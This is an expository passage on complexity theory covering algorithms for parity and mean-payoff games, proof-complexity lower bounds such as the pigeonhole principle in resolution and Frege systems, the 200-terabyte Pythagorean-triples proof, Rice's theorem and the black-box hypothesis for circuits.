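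In a *parity game*, each position has a whole number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. Checking a system against a specification in the modal μ-calculus, a logic for describing behaviour over time, amounts to solving such a game. Parity games translate efficiently into mean-payoff games.

Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, solved parity games with n positions and m different numbers in about n^(log m + 6) steps. This bound is *quasipolynomial*, meaning its exponent grows only as fast as a power of a logarithm. The new methods did not work for mean-payoff games until 2026. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, report that their theorem led to the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for these games.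 In October, OpenAI produced a quasipolynomial algorithm, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and so did Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Soleymani and Farina treat the unknown values of the positions as one point inside a high-dimensional cube. In each round, their algorithm finds which faces it can safely push inwards and shortens every side by an eighth.

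In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games...*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for games without chance moves, and so for parity games. The algorithm first solves a version in which later payoffs count for less. It keeps one strategy for each player and computes the values L and U, where Max's strategy secures at least L and Min's strategy holds Max to at most U. Each round improves the strategies so that the largest gap between L and U at least halves. The possible gaps fall into polynomially many ranges of size, so after polynomially many rounds the gap is exactly zero and each strategy certifies that the other is optimal. If the discount on later payoffs is slight enough, the same strategies are optimal in the original game. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for games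 with any number of chance moves.

In this case the two-sided certificate helped directly, because it gave the algorithm a gap to close and a test for when to stop. Pratt's certificate for primality did not help in this way. Finding it requires factoring n − 1, and the fast test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published in 2002 does not use it. The list of successes is also less impressive than it looks, since every question in P is in NP ∩ coNP, and for some of these questions a fast algorithm took more than 30 years to find. The successes also do not carry over to NP-complete questions. The day after OpenAI's October release, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of the released results brought P versus NP closer to being settled.

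Factoring is the main reason to doubt that the pattern is a law. For example, 1,906,001 has no factor between 1 and 1000, and the certificate is its factorisation, 1009 × 1889, with a Pratt certificate showing that each factor is prime. A complete factorisation can certify either a yes or a no to this kind of question, because every number has only one. But nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers, although the security of much encryption has depended on factoring being hard for decades. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm is fast, but it needs a quantum computer.

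There is a more general argument that NP ∩ coNP is larger than P. Suppose a function is easy to compute and maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, with different strings always giving different results. Given a result, the question is whether the original string has a 1 in a chosen position. The original string certifies either answer, because no other string gives that result. If the function is hard to reverse, the question must be hard to answer for at least one of the n positions. The encryption function of RSA, a widely used cryptosystem, is believed to be of this type, and anyone who can factor large numbers can reverse it.

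## Which true statements are known to have only enormous proofs?

If n + 1 pigeons share n holes, at least two must share one. When we write this *pigeonhole principle* as a propositional formula, every proof of it in resolution, the system behind most satisfiability solvers, is exponentially long. Theorists have found similar results for several proof systems since 1985. Each result applies to a single system, and the same formula can have a short proof in another.

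### Resolution

*Resolution* is a method for proving that a list of clauses is unsatisfiable. Its only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B are the rest of each clause. The rule is sound because B must hold if x is true and A must hold if x is false. A refutation is complete when it reaches the *empty clause*, which has no parts and so cannot be true.

Take the four clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

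| Step | From | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y; x or not y | x |
| 2 | not x or y; not x or not y | not x |
| 3 | x; not x | the empty clause |

A checker can easily verify each step of a refutation, so the refutation is a certificate of unsatisfiability, and the number of steps it needs is what matters. That number also limits how fast solvers can run. Razborov (2023) explains in *Propositional proof complexity* that when a solver of the dominant type finds a formula unsatisfiable, the record of its run amounts to a resolution refutation. Even a well-tuned solver of this type therefore needs at least as much time as it would take to write down the shortest refutation.

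### Why the pigeonhole formula needs long refutations

The pigeonhole formula has a variable p(i, j) for every pigeon i and hole j, which is true if the pigeon is in the hole. Its clauses state the opposite of the principle:

- for each pigeon i: p(i, 1) or p(i, 2) or … or p(i, n);
- for each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k: not p(i, j) or not p(k, j).

For three pigeons and two holes, the formula has nine clauses, and in general it has about n³/2. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of this formula has length exponential in n. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later found a simpler argument. In the version in Beame's course notes, a refutation for m = n + 1 pigeons must contain at least 2^(m/20) clauses.

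The argument uses only *critical* assignments, which leave out one pigeon and give each of the others its own hole. Under a critical assignment, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means that some other pigeon is in hole j. We can therefore rewrite every clause of the refutation as a list of positive statements of the form "pigeon i is in hole j", without changing which critical assignments satisfy it. We call a rewritten clause *wide* if it contains at least m²/10 of these statements, which is more than a tenth of all possible ones.

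Suppose a refutation has fewer than 2^(m/20) wide clauses. Some statement "pigeon i is in hole j" appears in at least a tenth of them, so we put that pigeon in that hole permanently. Every clause that contains the statement is now true and drops out. The remaining clauses form a refutation of the formula with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. We repeat this step, and each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining wide clauses. After at most 0.329m rounds, no wide clauses are left, but at least 0.671m pigeons remain.

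But every refutation must contain a clause with many statements. Call pigeon i *bad* for a clause if some critical assignment that leaves out i makes the clause false. Each clause of the original formula has at most one bad pigeon, and the empty clause has all pigeons bad. An assignment that makes a derived clause false also makes one of its two parent clauses false, so a derived clause has at most as many bad pigeons as its parents combined. If under a third of the pigeons are bad for each parent, then under two thirds are bad for the derived clause, so some clause in the refutation must have between one third and two thirds of the pigeons bad.

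Take a pigeon i that is bad for this clause, a critical assignment that leaves i out and makes the clause false, and a pigeon k that is not bad. Give k's hole to i. The new assignment leaves out k, so it makes the clause true. The only new fact is that i is in that hole, so the clause must contain this statement. Each pair of a bad pigeon and a pigeon that is not bad gives a different statement, so the number of statements in the clause is at least ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/9 of the square of the number of pigeons. For 0.671m pigeons this is just over m²/10, so a wide clause is left, which is a contradiction. The refutation therefore originally had at least 2^(m/20) wide clauses.

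With 2,000 pigeons, the formula has about four billion clauses, and every refutation has at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) clauses. With fewer than about 520 pigeons, the bound is smaller than the formula and so is uninformative.

### Width and random formulas

Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson turned the idea of removing wide clauses into a general method. The *width* of a refutation is the number of parts in its longest clause. Suppose a formula has n variables and at most w parts per clause, and every refutation of it has width at least W. In the form that Beame gives, their theorem is that every refutation then contains at least

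exp( min( (W − w)²/2n, W²/8n ) )

clauses. If W is a fixed fraction of n and w is constant, this is exponential in n. Theorists therefore only have to show that a refutation needs one long clause, which is often much easier than counting clauses.

The method gives a short proof of a theorem that Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi published in 1988. Suppose a formula has 6n random clauses, each containing three of n variables or their negations. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)⁶ⁿ, or about 0.9ⁿ. For large n, the formula is therefore almost certainly unsatisfiable, and Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that its resolution refutations are almost certainly exponentially long.

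In a typical formula of this kind, every small set of clauses contains more variables than clauses, so we can reserve a different variable for each clause in the set and use it to make that clause true. A contradiction therefore needs a number of clauses proportional to n. For each clause in a refutation, count the fewest original clauses that together imply it. This count is 1 for an original clause and large for the final contradiction. A derived clause's count is at most the sum of its parents' counts, so some derived clause must have an intermediate count. The original clauses counted for it contain many more variables than there are clauses. The derived clause must contain at least as many variables as this surplus, so it is long.

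A formula can have a short proof even if every proof of it needs long clauses. Beame describes formulas about orderings that have N variables and polynomial-size refutations, but every refutation has width at least about √N. The theorem also doesn't help with the pigeonhole formula itself, which has about n² variables but needs a width of only about n.

### The same formula in other systems

The multipliers of Farkas's lemma cannot refute formulas that are satisfied when variables may take values such as ½. *Cutting planes* is a proof system that adds a rounding rule to them. If the left side of an inequality has only whole-number coefficients and is at most 1.5, it is at most 1. For three pigeons and one hole, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 or 0 according to whether each pigeon is in the hole. The hole clauses become

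x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1
x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1
x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Repeating this with one more pigeon at each step proves that each hole contains at most one of the n + 1 pigeons. Summing over the holes shows that at most n pigeons have a hole, but the pigeon clauses sum to at least n + 1. The refutation has polynomial size.

Resolution can also refute the formula quickly if it may introduce abbreviations, which makes it *extended resolution*. Stephen Cook showed this in 1976 by removing one pigeon and one hole at a time. The new variable q(i, j) abbreviates

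p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)).

In this new arrangement, the pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole that the last pigeon had. Resolution can derive that n pigeons now fit into n − 1 holes, and the refutation repeats this round until two pigeons are left with one hole. There are about n rounds of about n³ steps each, so the refutation has about n⁴ steps.

A Frege system, the calculus of logic textbooks, allows any propositional formula as a line of a proof but no abbreviations. Writing out Cook's abbreviations in full would triple the length of the formulas in every round. In 1987 Samuel Buss avoided this with a polynomial-size Frege proof that uses short formulas to count the pigeons that have a hole and compare the total with the number of holes. Krajíček (2026) notes in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems...* that formulas with a constant number of layers are enough for a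 short proof if they can contain gates that compare a count with a threshold.

The pigeonhole formula is hard for resolution because clauses are poorly suited to counting. Whether a statement has only enormous proofs depends on both the statement and the proof system.

### How far the lower bounds reach

The main systems differ in what they allow as a line of a proof.

| System | What a line can be | Formulas that need superpolynomial proofs | Pigeonhole proofs |
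|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | pigeonhole (1985), random (1988) | exponential |
| Cutting planes | a linear inequality | clique-colouring (1997), random with clauses of about log n parts (2017) | polynomial |
| Bounded-depth Frege | a formula with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" | pigeonhole (1988) | exponential |
| AC⁰[p]-Frege, depth 2 | two layers, which can also count modulo a prime p | random with slowly growing clauses (2026) | open |
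| AC⁰[p]-Frege, depth 3 or more | the same with more layers | none known | open |
| Frege | any propositional formula | none known | polynomial |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with abbreviations | none known | polynomial |

The order only roughly follows increasing strength, since cutting planes has short proofs of the pigeonhole formula and bounded-depth Frege does not. A small change to a formula can also make a shorter proof possible. According to Razborov, the formula with 2n pigeons instead of n + 1 has a depth-2 Frege proof of size n^O(log n).

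The *clique-colouring* formulas in the table state that a graph has k points all joined to one another, but that its points can be coloured with k − 1 colours so that joined points have different colours. *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (2026) showed that formulas stating that a random graph contains a large set of points all joined to one another are also hard for cutting planes. Razborov lists as open whether the same is true of random formulas with clauses of constant length.

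Researchers have misjudged which formulas are hard before. A *Tseitin formula* claims that, in a graph with an odd number of points, some of the lines can be chosen so that every point touches an odd number of chosen lines. This is impossible because adding up the chosen lines at each point would give an odd total, but each line has two ends and is counted twice. If the graph has no bottlenecks, these formulas need exponential-size proofs in resolution and bounded-depth Frege, and many researchers expected the same of cutting planes. In 2020 Daniel Dadush and Samarth Tiwari found cutting-planes proofs of size n^O(log n), which is much smaller than exponential.

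For more than three decades nobody could prove a superpolynomial lower bound for AC⁰[p]-Frege. The lower-bound proofs for bounded-depth Frege fix some variables at random, which reduces formulas with few layers to simple ones. This does not work for counting modulo 2, because fixing some of the bits in a parity still leaves a parity. For circuits, Razborov and Roman Smolensky had solved the problem in 1987 by approximating each gate with a low-degree polynomial. Their method does not transfer directly to proofs, because each approximation is wrong for a few assignments, and an approximated line may then no longer follow from the approximated lines before it.

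Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, found a way round a closely related difficulty in September 2026, with substantial help from Claude and GPT models. The result concerns *resolution over parities*, a small part of AC⁰[2]-Frege whose lines look like "x + y + z is odd, or u + v is even". In the *bit pigeonhole* formula there are n = 2^ℓ holes, and each of the n + 1 pigeons chooses one by an ℓ-bit label. Braun proved that every refutation has more than

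exp( n / (32768 ℓ²) )

lines if ℓ is at least 32. At ℓ = 32 this is e¹²⁸, or about 10⁵⁵ lines, for a formula with about 10²⁸ clauses. Earlier bounds of this strength had applied only to proofs of limited depth or with restrictions on how they reuse parities. Braun's main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean.

The argument translates a short refutation into *polynomial calculus*, where each line is a polynomial equation and the highest degree measures the proof's difficulty. Some lines have no suitable low-degree translation, so Braun multiplies the whole translated proof by one polynomial f that vanishes wherever these lines would cause problems. This changes the refutation's last line from the contradiction 1 = 0 to f = 0. A separate argument shows that the pigeonhole equations do not imply f = 0 at such a low degree, so the short refutation cannot exist.

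In *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*, Pang (2026) applied the multiplier to the errors in Razborov and Smolensky's approximation. As a result, a strong enough lower bound on degree in polynomial calculus implies a lower bound on proof length in AC⁰[p]-Frege. The required degree is very close to n/2 and gets closer with each added layer.

On 30 October 2026, *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) reached the degree needed for two layers. The proofs were mainly conceived by two ChatGPT models. The formulas are random, with n variables, k parts per clause and n2ᵏ clauses, where k grows with n but no faster than log n. Refuting them in polynomial calculus requires a degree above n/2 − 4n/√k, so their depth-2 proofs have length at least n^(c√k) for some constant c > 0. The paper also shows that they have polynomial-calculus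 refutations of degree about n/2 − n ln(k)/2k. This is too low for the method to work with three layers, so the next step requires different formulas.

In *AC^0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove that Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds are Hard*, Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret (2025) constructed formulas that have no short AC⁰[p]-Frege proofs for any constant number of layers, but nobody knows whether the formulas are tautologies. If they are not, they have no proofs simply because they are not always true.

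### Candidates for Frege systems

It is difficult even to guess which tautologies might need long proofs in Frege and extended Frege. We usually need a proof to be sure that a formula is a tautology, and Lu and colleagues point out that known methods of proof usually translate into short Frege or extended Frege proofs. A formula that we know how to prove is therefore a poor candidate. The only candidates Razborov considers plausible are random formulas, which are almost certainly unsatisfiable but offer no obvious starting point for a proof, and formulas stating that problems in NP have no small circuits.

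The statements about circuits come from a more general construction, the *proof complexity generator*. It starts with an efficient function G that turns n bits into a longer string of N bits. If n is 100 and N is 1,001, G has at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰¹ strings, so almost every string is not an output. The 100-bit input that produces an output is a short witness that the string is an output, but there is no obvious short certificate that a string is not one. G is a proof complexity generator against a proof system if the system has no short proof of "y is not an output of G" for any y. In the circuit version, G takes the description of a small circuit and writes out the circuit's answer to every possible input. Proving that a table of answers is not an output of G means proving that no small circuit computes it.

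Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, showed that such generators follow from a weaker assumption. In a *demi-bits generator*, only a noticeable fraction of the strings y must lack short proofs. Keeping a random selection of its output bits produces, with constant probability, a proof complexity generator.

The proof uses a lemma of Alain Pajor about sets of N-bit strings. If a set contains S strings, there are at least S selections of positions for which every possible pattern of bits occurs somewhere in the set. The proof applies this lemma to the set of strings y that have no short proof of not being an output of G. For each of these selections, every pattern y′ on the selected positions is part of some y in the set. A short proof that y′ is not an output of the shortened generator would also prove that y is not an output of G,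 so y′ has no such proof. S is a constant fraction of 2^N, the number of possible selections, so a random selection works with constant probability. Suitable demi-bits generators are still only conjectured to exist.

### Why these results do not settle NP versus coNP

By Cook and Reckhow's theorem, proving NP ≠ coNP means showing that every proof system lacks short proofs of some tautologies. A lower bound for one system is not enough, because another system may have short proofs of the same tautologies. For example, we can extend resolution with a rule that accepts every pigeonhole formula as unsatisfiable without further argument. The checker can recognise these formulas quickly and none of them is satisfiable, so this is a legitimate proof system in which they all have proofs of length zero. The same method works for any family of tautologies that an efficient procedure can recognise,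 so no such family is hard for all systems. Even a lower bound for extended Frege would leave infinitely many other systems to rule out.

The methods may not carry over to stronger systems either. In *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems*, de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues (2026) warn that many bounds for weak systems might depend on those systems being unable to prove simple principles such as the pigeonhole principle. Such bounds would fail for strong systems, which can prove these principles. The paper's own bound avoids this problem. It covers proofs that may use any sound inference, but each line has a limited size and can be used only once. These systems have short refutations of the pigeonhole formula, but not of formulas stating that a typical random graph contains a large set of points all joined to one another. The size limit is essential, because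 a proof with lines as long as the formula could state the whole formula in one line and derive the contradiction in the next.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced the 200-terabyte proof that every split of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves a Pythagorean triple entirely within one group. Their formula has a variable for each number, and the variable is true if the number is in the first group. Each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅).

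A satisfying assignment for the numbers up to 7,824 takes 978 bytes, and anyone can verify it by checking fewer than 10,000 triples. Proving that the formula for 7,825 is unsatisfiable took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof is about 200 billion times as large as the assignment.

The proof is in a format called DRAT, which many solvers use, and consists of a list of clauses to add and delete. To check an added clause, the checker usually assumes that all its parts are false and works out what this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause follows from the others. For the four-clause formula in the table of resolution steps above, a DRAT proof needs only two lines, the clause x and the empty clause. If x is false, (x or y) forces y to be true and (x or not y) forces it to be false. Once the proof has added x, the other two clauses contradict each other in the same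 way. DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the others, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A proof can therefore introduce abbreviations, as in extended resolution. Deletions keep the set of current clauses small enough to fit in the checker's memory.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. It is still about 70 million times larger than the assignment for 7,824. It takes less storage than the full proof but more work to check, because whoever uses it has to repeat much of the solver's work.

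Nobody has shown that this formula needs a long proof, and the solver may have missed a much shorter one. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2020 that unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. For any formula F, they consider a second formula stating that F has a resolution refutation of a certain polynomial size. This second formula has a short refutation exactly when F is satisfiable, so an efficient method for finding short refutations would decide whether F is satisfiable.

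*The Proof Analysis Problem* (Arteche, Atserias and colleagues, 2025) shows how to efficiently extract a satisfying assignment of F from any short refutation of the second formula. It also constructs specific unsatisfiable formulas that need exponentially long resolution refutations, although ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot prove even a quadratic lower bound on the length of those refutations.

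## What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Every tautology can be proved, if only by a table of all its truth assignments. No such table exists for a program that takes any natural number as input, because there are infinitely many inputs and the program may run forever on some of them. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can decide whether what such a program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all such programs or none.

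The programs considered here take a natural number as input and either output a natural number or run forever. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. "Never outputs 0" is semantic and non-trivial. "Contains a loop" is not semantic, because we can add a useless loop to a program without changing its results. A procedure *decides* a property if, for every program, it correctly determines whether the program has the property and then stops.

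By *Rice's theorem*, no procedure can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. If some programs meet a specification of their results and others violate it, no procedure can sort all programs into correct and flawed.

### Proof from the halting problem

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a program p stops on an input x. Suppose a procedure H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p, coded as a number, and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if p stops, and stops if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, so H cannot exist. Floyd (1988), in *Undecidability of the Halting Problem, Oblivious Programs, and Rice's Theorem*, states that machines with access to any oracle also cannot solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle.

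To show that "never outputs 0" is undecidable, take any p and x and write this program T, which accepts an input n but ignores it:

1. Run p on x and discard the result.
2. Output 0.

If p stops on x, T outputs 0 on every input. If p runs forever on x, T never reaches its second line, so it never outputs 0. A procedure that decides whether a program ever outputs 0 could therefore solve the halting problem by examining T. Writing T down is easy even when p runs forever, because we do not have to run T.

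The same construction works for every non-trivial semantic property. A program is *silent* if it never outputs anything. Suppose silent programs lack the property and q is a program that has it. (If silent programs have the property, the argument applies to its opposite.) Let T run p on x and then run q on n. If p stops on x, T computes the same results as q, so it has the property. Otherwise T is silent and lacks it.

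### What a finite search can confirm

Rice's theorem applies equally to a property and its opposite, since a procedure that decides one also decides the other. The asymmetry between flaws and correctness appears when we require only that a search confirm a property, rather than decide it. A search *confirms* a property if it stops for every program that has the property and runs forever for every program that lacks it.

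A search can confirm that a program outputs 0 on some input. In round n, it runs the program for n steps on each input from 0 to n − 1. If the program outputs 0 on input 7 after 500 steps, the search finds this in round 500. The numbers 7 and 500 are then a certificate, which a checker can verify by repeating that one run. Such certificates are finite but not always short. If we could compute from a program's length a limit on how many rounds the search needs, we could decide the property by answering "no" when the search reached the limit without finding a 0, but the property is undecidable.

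No search can confirm every true case of "never outputs 0". The program T above has this property exactly when p runs forever on x. If such a search existed, we could run it on T while also running p on x. One of the two would have to stop, and we could solve the halting problem by seeing which one did.

This also rules out a universal certificate format, even with no limit on length. Suppose that every program that never outputs 0 had a finite certificate, and that a mechanical checker rejected all false ones. A search could then confirm the property by trying every string until the checker accepted one. No search can do this for every such program, so every format leaves some correct programs without a certificate. Tautologies all have certificates, and the open question is only how long those certificates must be.

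Rice also described a general way to construct properties that a search can confirm. It begins with a list of finite sets of outputs, and the search stops as soon as a program's outputs include one of these sets. He conjectured that every property a search can confirm can be constructed this way. The general result is now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem, and its standard source is Norman Shapiro's *Degrees of computability* (1956).

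A *finite part* of a program's behaviour is a finite list of inputs with the program's outputs for them. We can treat this list as a program that runs forever on all other inputs. By the *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, if a search can confirm a semantic property, a program has that property exactly when some finite part of its behaviour has it. The proof excludes two cases.

Suppose first that a finite part g has the property, but a program f whose behaviour includes g lacks it. Let T be the program that, on input n, outputs g's answer if n is on g's list, and otherwise runs p on x and then f on n. If p runs forever on x, T behaves like g and has the property. If p stops, T behaves like f and lacks it. A search that confirms the property would then confirm that p runs forever on x, which no search can do for every p and x.

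Now suppose that f has the property but no finite part of its behaviour does. On input n, the program T runs p on x for n steps. If p has not stopped, T then runs f on n. Otherwise, T runs forever. If p never stops, T behaves like f and has the property. If p stops after s steps, T can give outputs only for inputs below s, so it behaves like a finite part of f and lacks the property. The search would again confirm that p runs forever.

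"Outputs 0 on some input" passes the test because a single pair such as "7 gives 0" is a finite part with the property, and adding more pairs cannot remove it. "Never outputs 0" fails because the empty list has the property, but adding "7 gives 0" removes it.

| Property | Can a search confirm it? | Can a search confirm its opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 on some input | yes | no |
| Gives at least ten different outputs | yes | no |
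| Never gives two inputs the same output | no | yes |
| Outputs n² on every input n | no | no |

The empty list is a finite part of every program's behaviour. So if silent programs, which never give an answer, have a property that a search can confirm, then every program has it, as Rice had already shown. Silent programs meet every specification of the form "any answer the program gives is right", so no search can confirm correctness in this sense. If the specification also requires an answer on every input, as in the last row, a search cannot in general confirm flaws either.

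### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem concerns methods that work for all programs. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions, and the two-sentence proof of the repaired midpoint line is an example. A buyer can also reject any program that comes without a proof. Somebody then has to find each proof, and the buyer will turn away correct programs for which nobody has found one.

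The theorem also does not cover properties that depend on how a program is written or how it runs. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which we can find out by running it for seven steps. A rule about a program's text can guarantee something about its results. If every output instruction in a program outputs the constant 1, the program never outputs 0. Type systems use more elaborate rules of this kind. But such a rule rejects a harmless program that has "output 0" in a branch it never reaches. By Rice's theorem, no mechanical rule can accept exactly the programs that never output 0.

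#### Languages in which every program stops

Some programming languages guarantee that every program stops. One such language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and the functions it can compute are called *primitive recursive*. Matos (2016) points out in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that Rice's theorem is false for these functions. For example, we can decide whether a program in this language outputs 0 on input 5 by running it once.

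However, "never outputs 0" remains undecidable. Matos uses a function that simulates another program for a given number of steps. For fixed p and x, let

f(t) = 0 if p stops on x at exactly step t, and f(t) = 1 otherwise.

This function always gives an answer, and p runs forever on x if and only if the function never outputs 0. So any single input can be checked in finite time, but no procedure can decide whether all inputs pass. Rice had also remarked that considering only primitive recursive functions does not help. His remark does not contradict Matos, because Rice considered only properties of the set of all outputs, not which input produces which output.

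A language that guarantees termination also cannot express every program that always stops. If we number its programs f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, the function that sends n to fₙ(n) + 1 is computable and always gives an answer. But it differs from each fₙ on input n, so no program in the language computes it.

#### Bounded time and memory

A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it has repeated one and will loop forever. This makes the halting problem decidable for such programs, but the procedure is rarely practical. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

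A time limit that grows with the input is not enough to make "never outputs 0" decidable, since computing f(t) takes little more than t steps. We must also limit the size of the input, so that the claim covers finitely many runs. The remaining question is whether the claim has a short certificate.

#### Answering "don't know"

A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". Such a checker is *sound* if it approves only correct programs, and *incomplete* if it fails to approve some correct ones. For example, a checker that tracks only the signs of numbers can show that a program that outputs n × n + 1 never outputs 0, because n × n is at least zero and adding 1 makes the result positive. A program that outputs n × n − n + 1 also never outputs 0, because n × n is at least n for every natural number n. But subtracting one non-negative number from another can give any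 sign, so the checker answers "don't know".

We can make the checker more precise, for instance by adding the rule that n × n is at least n, but it will always miss infinitely many correct programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those to a list of approved programs and get a search that confirms every program that never outputs 0, which is impossible. Soundness alone is not useful either, since a checker that always returns "don't know" is sound.

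### Does it help to read a circuit?

Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, states the Rice–Shapiro theorem as saying that a search that can read a program's text can confirm the same semantic properties as one that can only run the program on inputs of its choice. In a language where every program stops, the text also provides a useful upper bound on the program's size. Hoyrup shows that any property a search can confirm from the text can also be confirmed from runs and such a bound. Since there are only finitely many programs up to the bound, the search can discard those whose outputs differ from the observed ones while trying to confirm the property for each of the others. It stops once it has discarded or confirmed every candidate.

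Complexity theorists have asked a similar question about *Boolean circuits*, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates with n input bits and one output bit. We can decide every semantic property of a circuit by computing its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs, so the question is which properties an algorithm can decide in polynomial time.

#### Counting properties

Rice's theorem becomes false if we replace "program" with "circuit" and "decidable" with "decidable in polynomial time". Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan pointed out that "outputs 0 when all input bits are 0" is a non-trivial semantic property, and running the circuit once decides it. They instead considered *counting properties*, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as whether that number is zero or whether it is odd.

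Borchert and Stephan proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard as any question in UP, the class of NP questions for which every "yes" instance has exactly one certificate. For any such property there is a number k for which exactly one of the counts k and k + 1 has the property. Given a circuit C that outputs 1 on at most one input, we can add inputs and gates so that the new circuit outputs 1 on exactly k further inputs. The new circuit's count is k if C is unsatisfiable and k + 1 if C is satisfiable, so an algorithm that decides the counting property can be used to decide whether C is satisfiable.

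Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the result to questions with at most a fixed number of certificates per instance. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found an efficient randomised translation that has a reasonable chance of turning a satisfiable circuit into one with exactly one satisfying input, and never makes an unsatisfiable circuit satisfiable. An efficient algorithm for any non-trivial counting property would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for satisfiability.

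#### The black-box hypothesis

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) proposed a different analogue as a conjecture. If an efficient randomised algorithm can decide a semantic property by reading the circuit, another can decide it by only running the circuit, given an upper bound on its size. This conjecture, now called the *black-box hypothesis*, implies P ≠ NP. An algorithm that can only run a circuit cannot distinguish one that always outputs 0 from one that outputs 1 on a single hidden input, unless it tries a large fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient randomised algorithm can decide satisfiability by reading the circuit either.

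A perfect *obfuscator* would rewrite programs so that their text reveals nothing more than running them does. Such a tool would prove the hypothesis, but Barak and colleagues showed that none works for all programs. The basic idea uses two programs with secret strings α and β. Program A outputs β on input α and 0 on everything else. Program B takes another program, runs it on α and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the text of A, however scrambled, can feed it to B and get 1. But with only the ability to run A, they would have almost no chance of guessing α, so A would look like a program that always outputs 0. A circuit's input is too small to contain another circuit, so the version for circuits uses encryption.

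One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, this construction refutes a variant of the hypothesis in which the algorithm has to be right only on circuits from a chosen family. The original hypothesis requires right answers on all circuits, and *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes it as a major open problem.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is fairly easy, and prove this for some kinds of counterexample. Suppose an efficient algorithm decides a property from a circuit's text, and there is a small circuit F that gains or loses the property if we change its output on any one of many *sensitive* inputs. We can test whether a circuit C is satisfiable by using the random translation to get a circuit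 with at most one satisfying input, and shifting that input to a random position. We then reverse F's output wherever the resulting circuit outputs 1. If C is unsatisfiable, F does not change. If C is satisfiable, the change may fall on a sensitive input, and the algorithm for the property then gives a different answer. Every non-trivial counting property has a suitable F, with at least half of all inputs sensitive, so an efficient algorithm for any such property would give polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability.

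For other properties with exponentially many sensitive inputs, the method gives circuits of size 2^o(n). Impagliazzo and colleagues took this as evidence against such counterexamples, because the circuits would refute a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 refuted the hypothesis, including this version, so this is no longer evidence against the counterexamples. Those algorithms do not provide the circuits, because translating a large circuit into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

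For some restricted kinds of circuit, reading the circuit certainly helps. A *read-once branching program* is a graph in which each point tests one input bit and the result determines which arrow to follow next. No path tests the same bit twice. Some input produces the output 1 exactly when a path leads from the start to an endpoint marked 1, so a simple graph search can determine whether such an input exists. Someone who can only run the program may need about 2ⁿ trials to find out, where n is the number of input bits.

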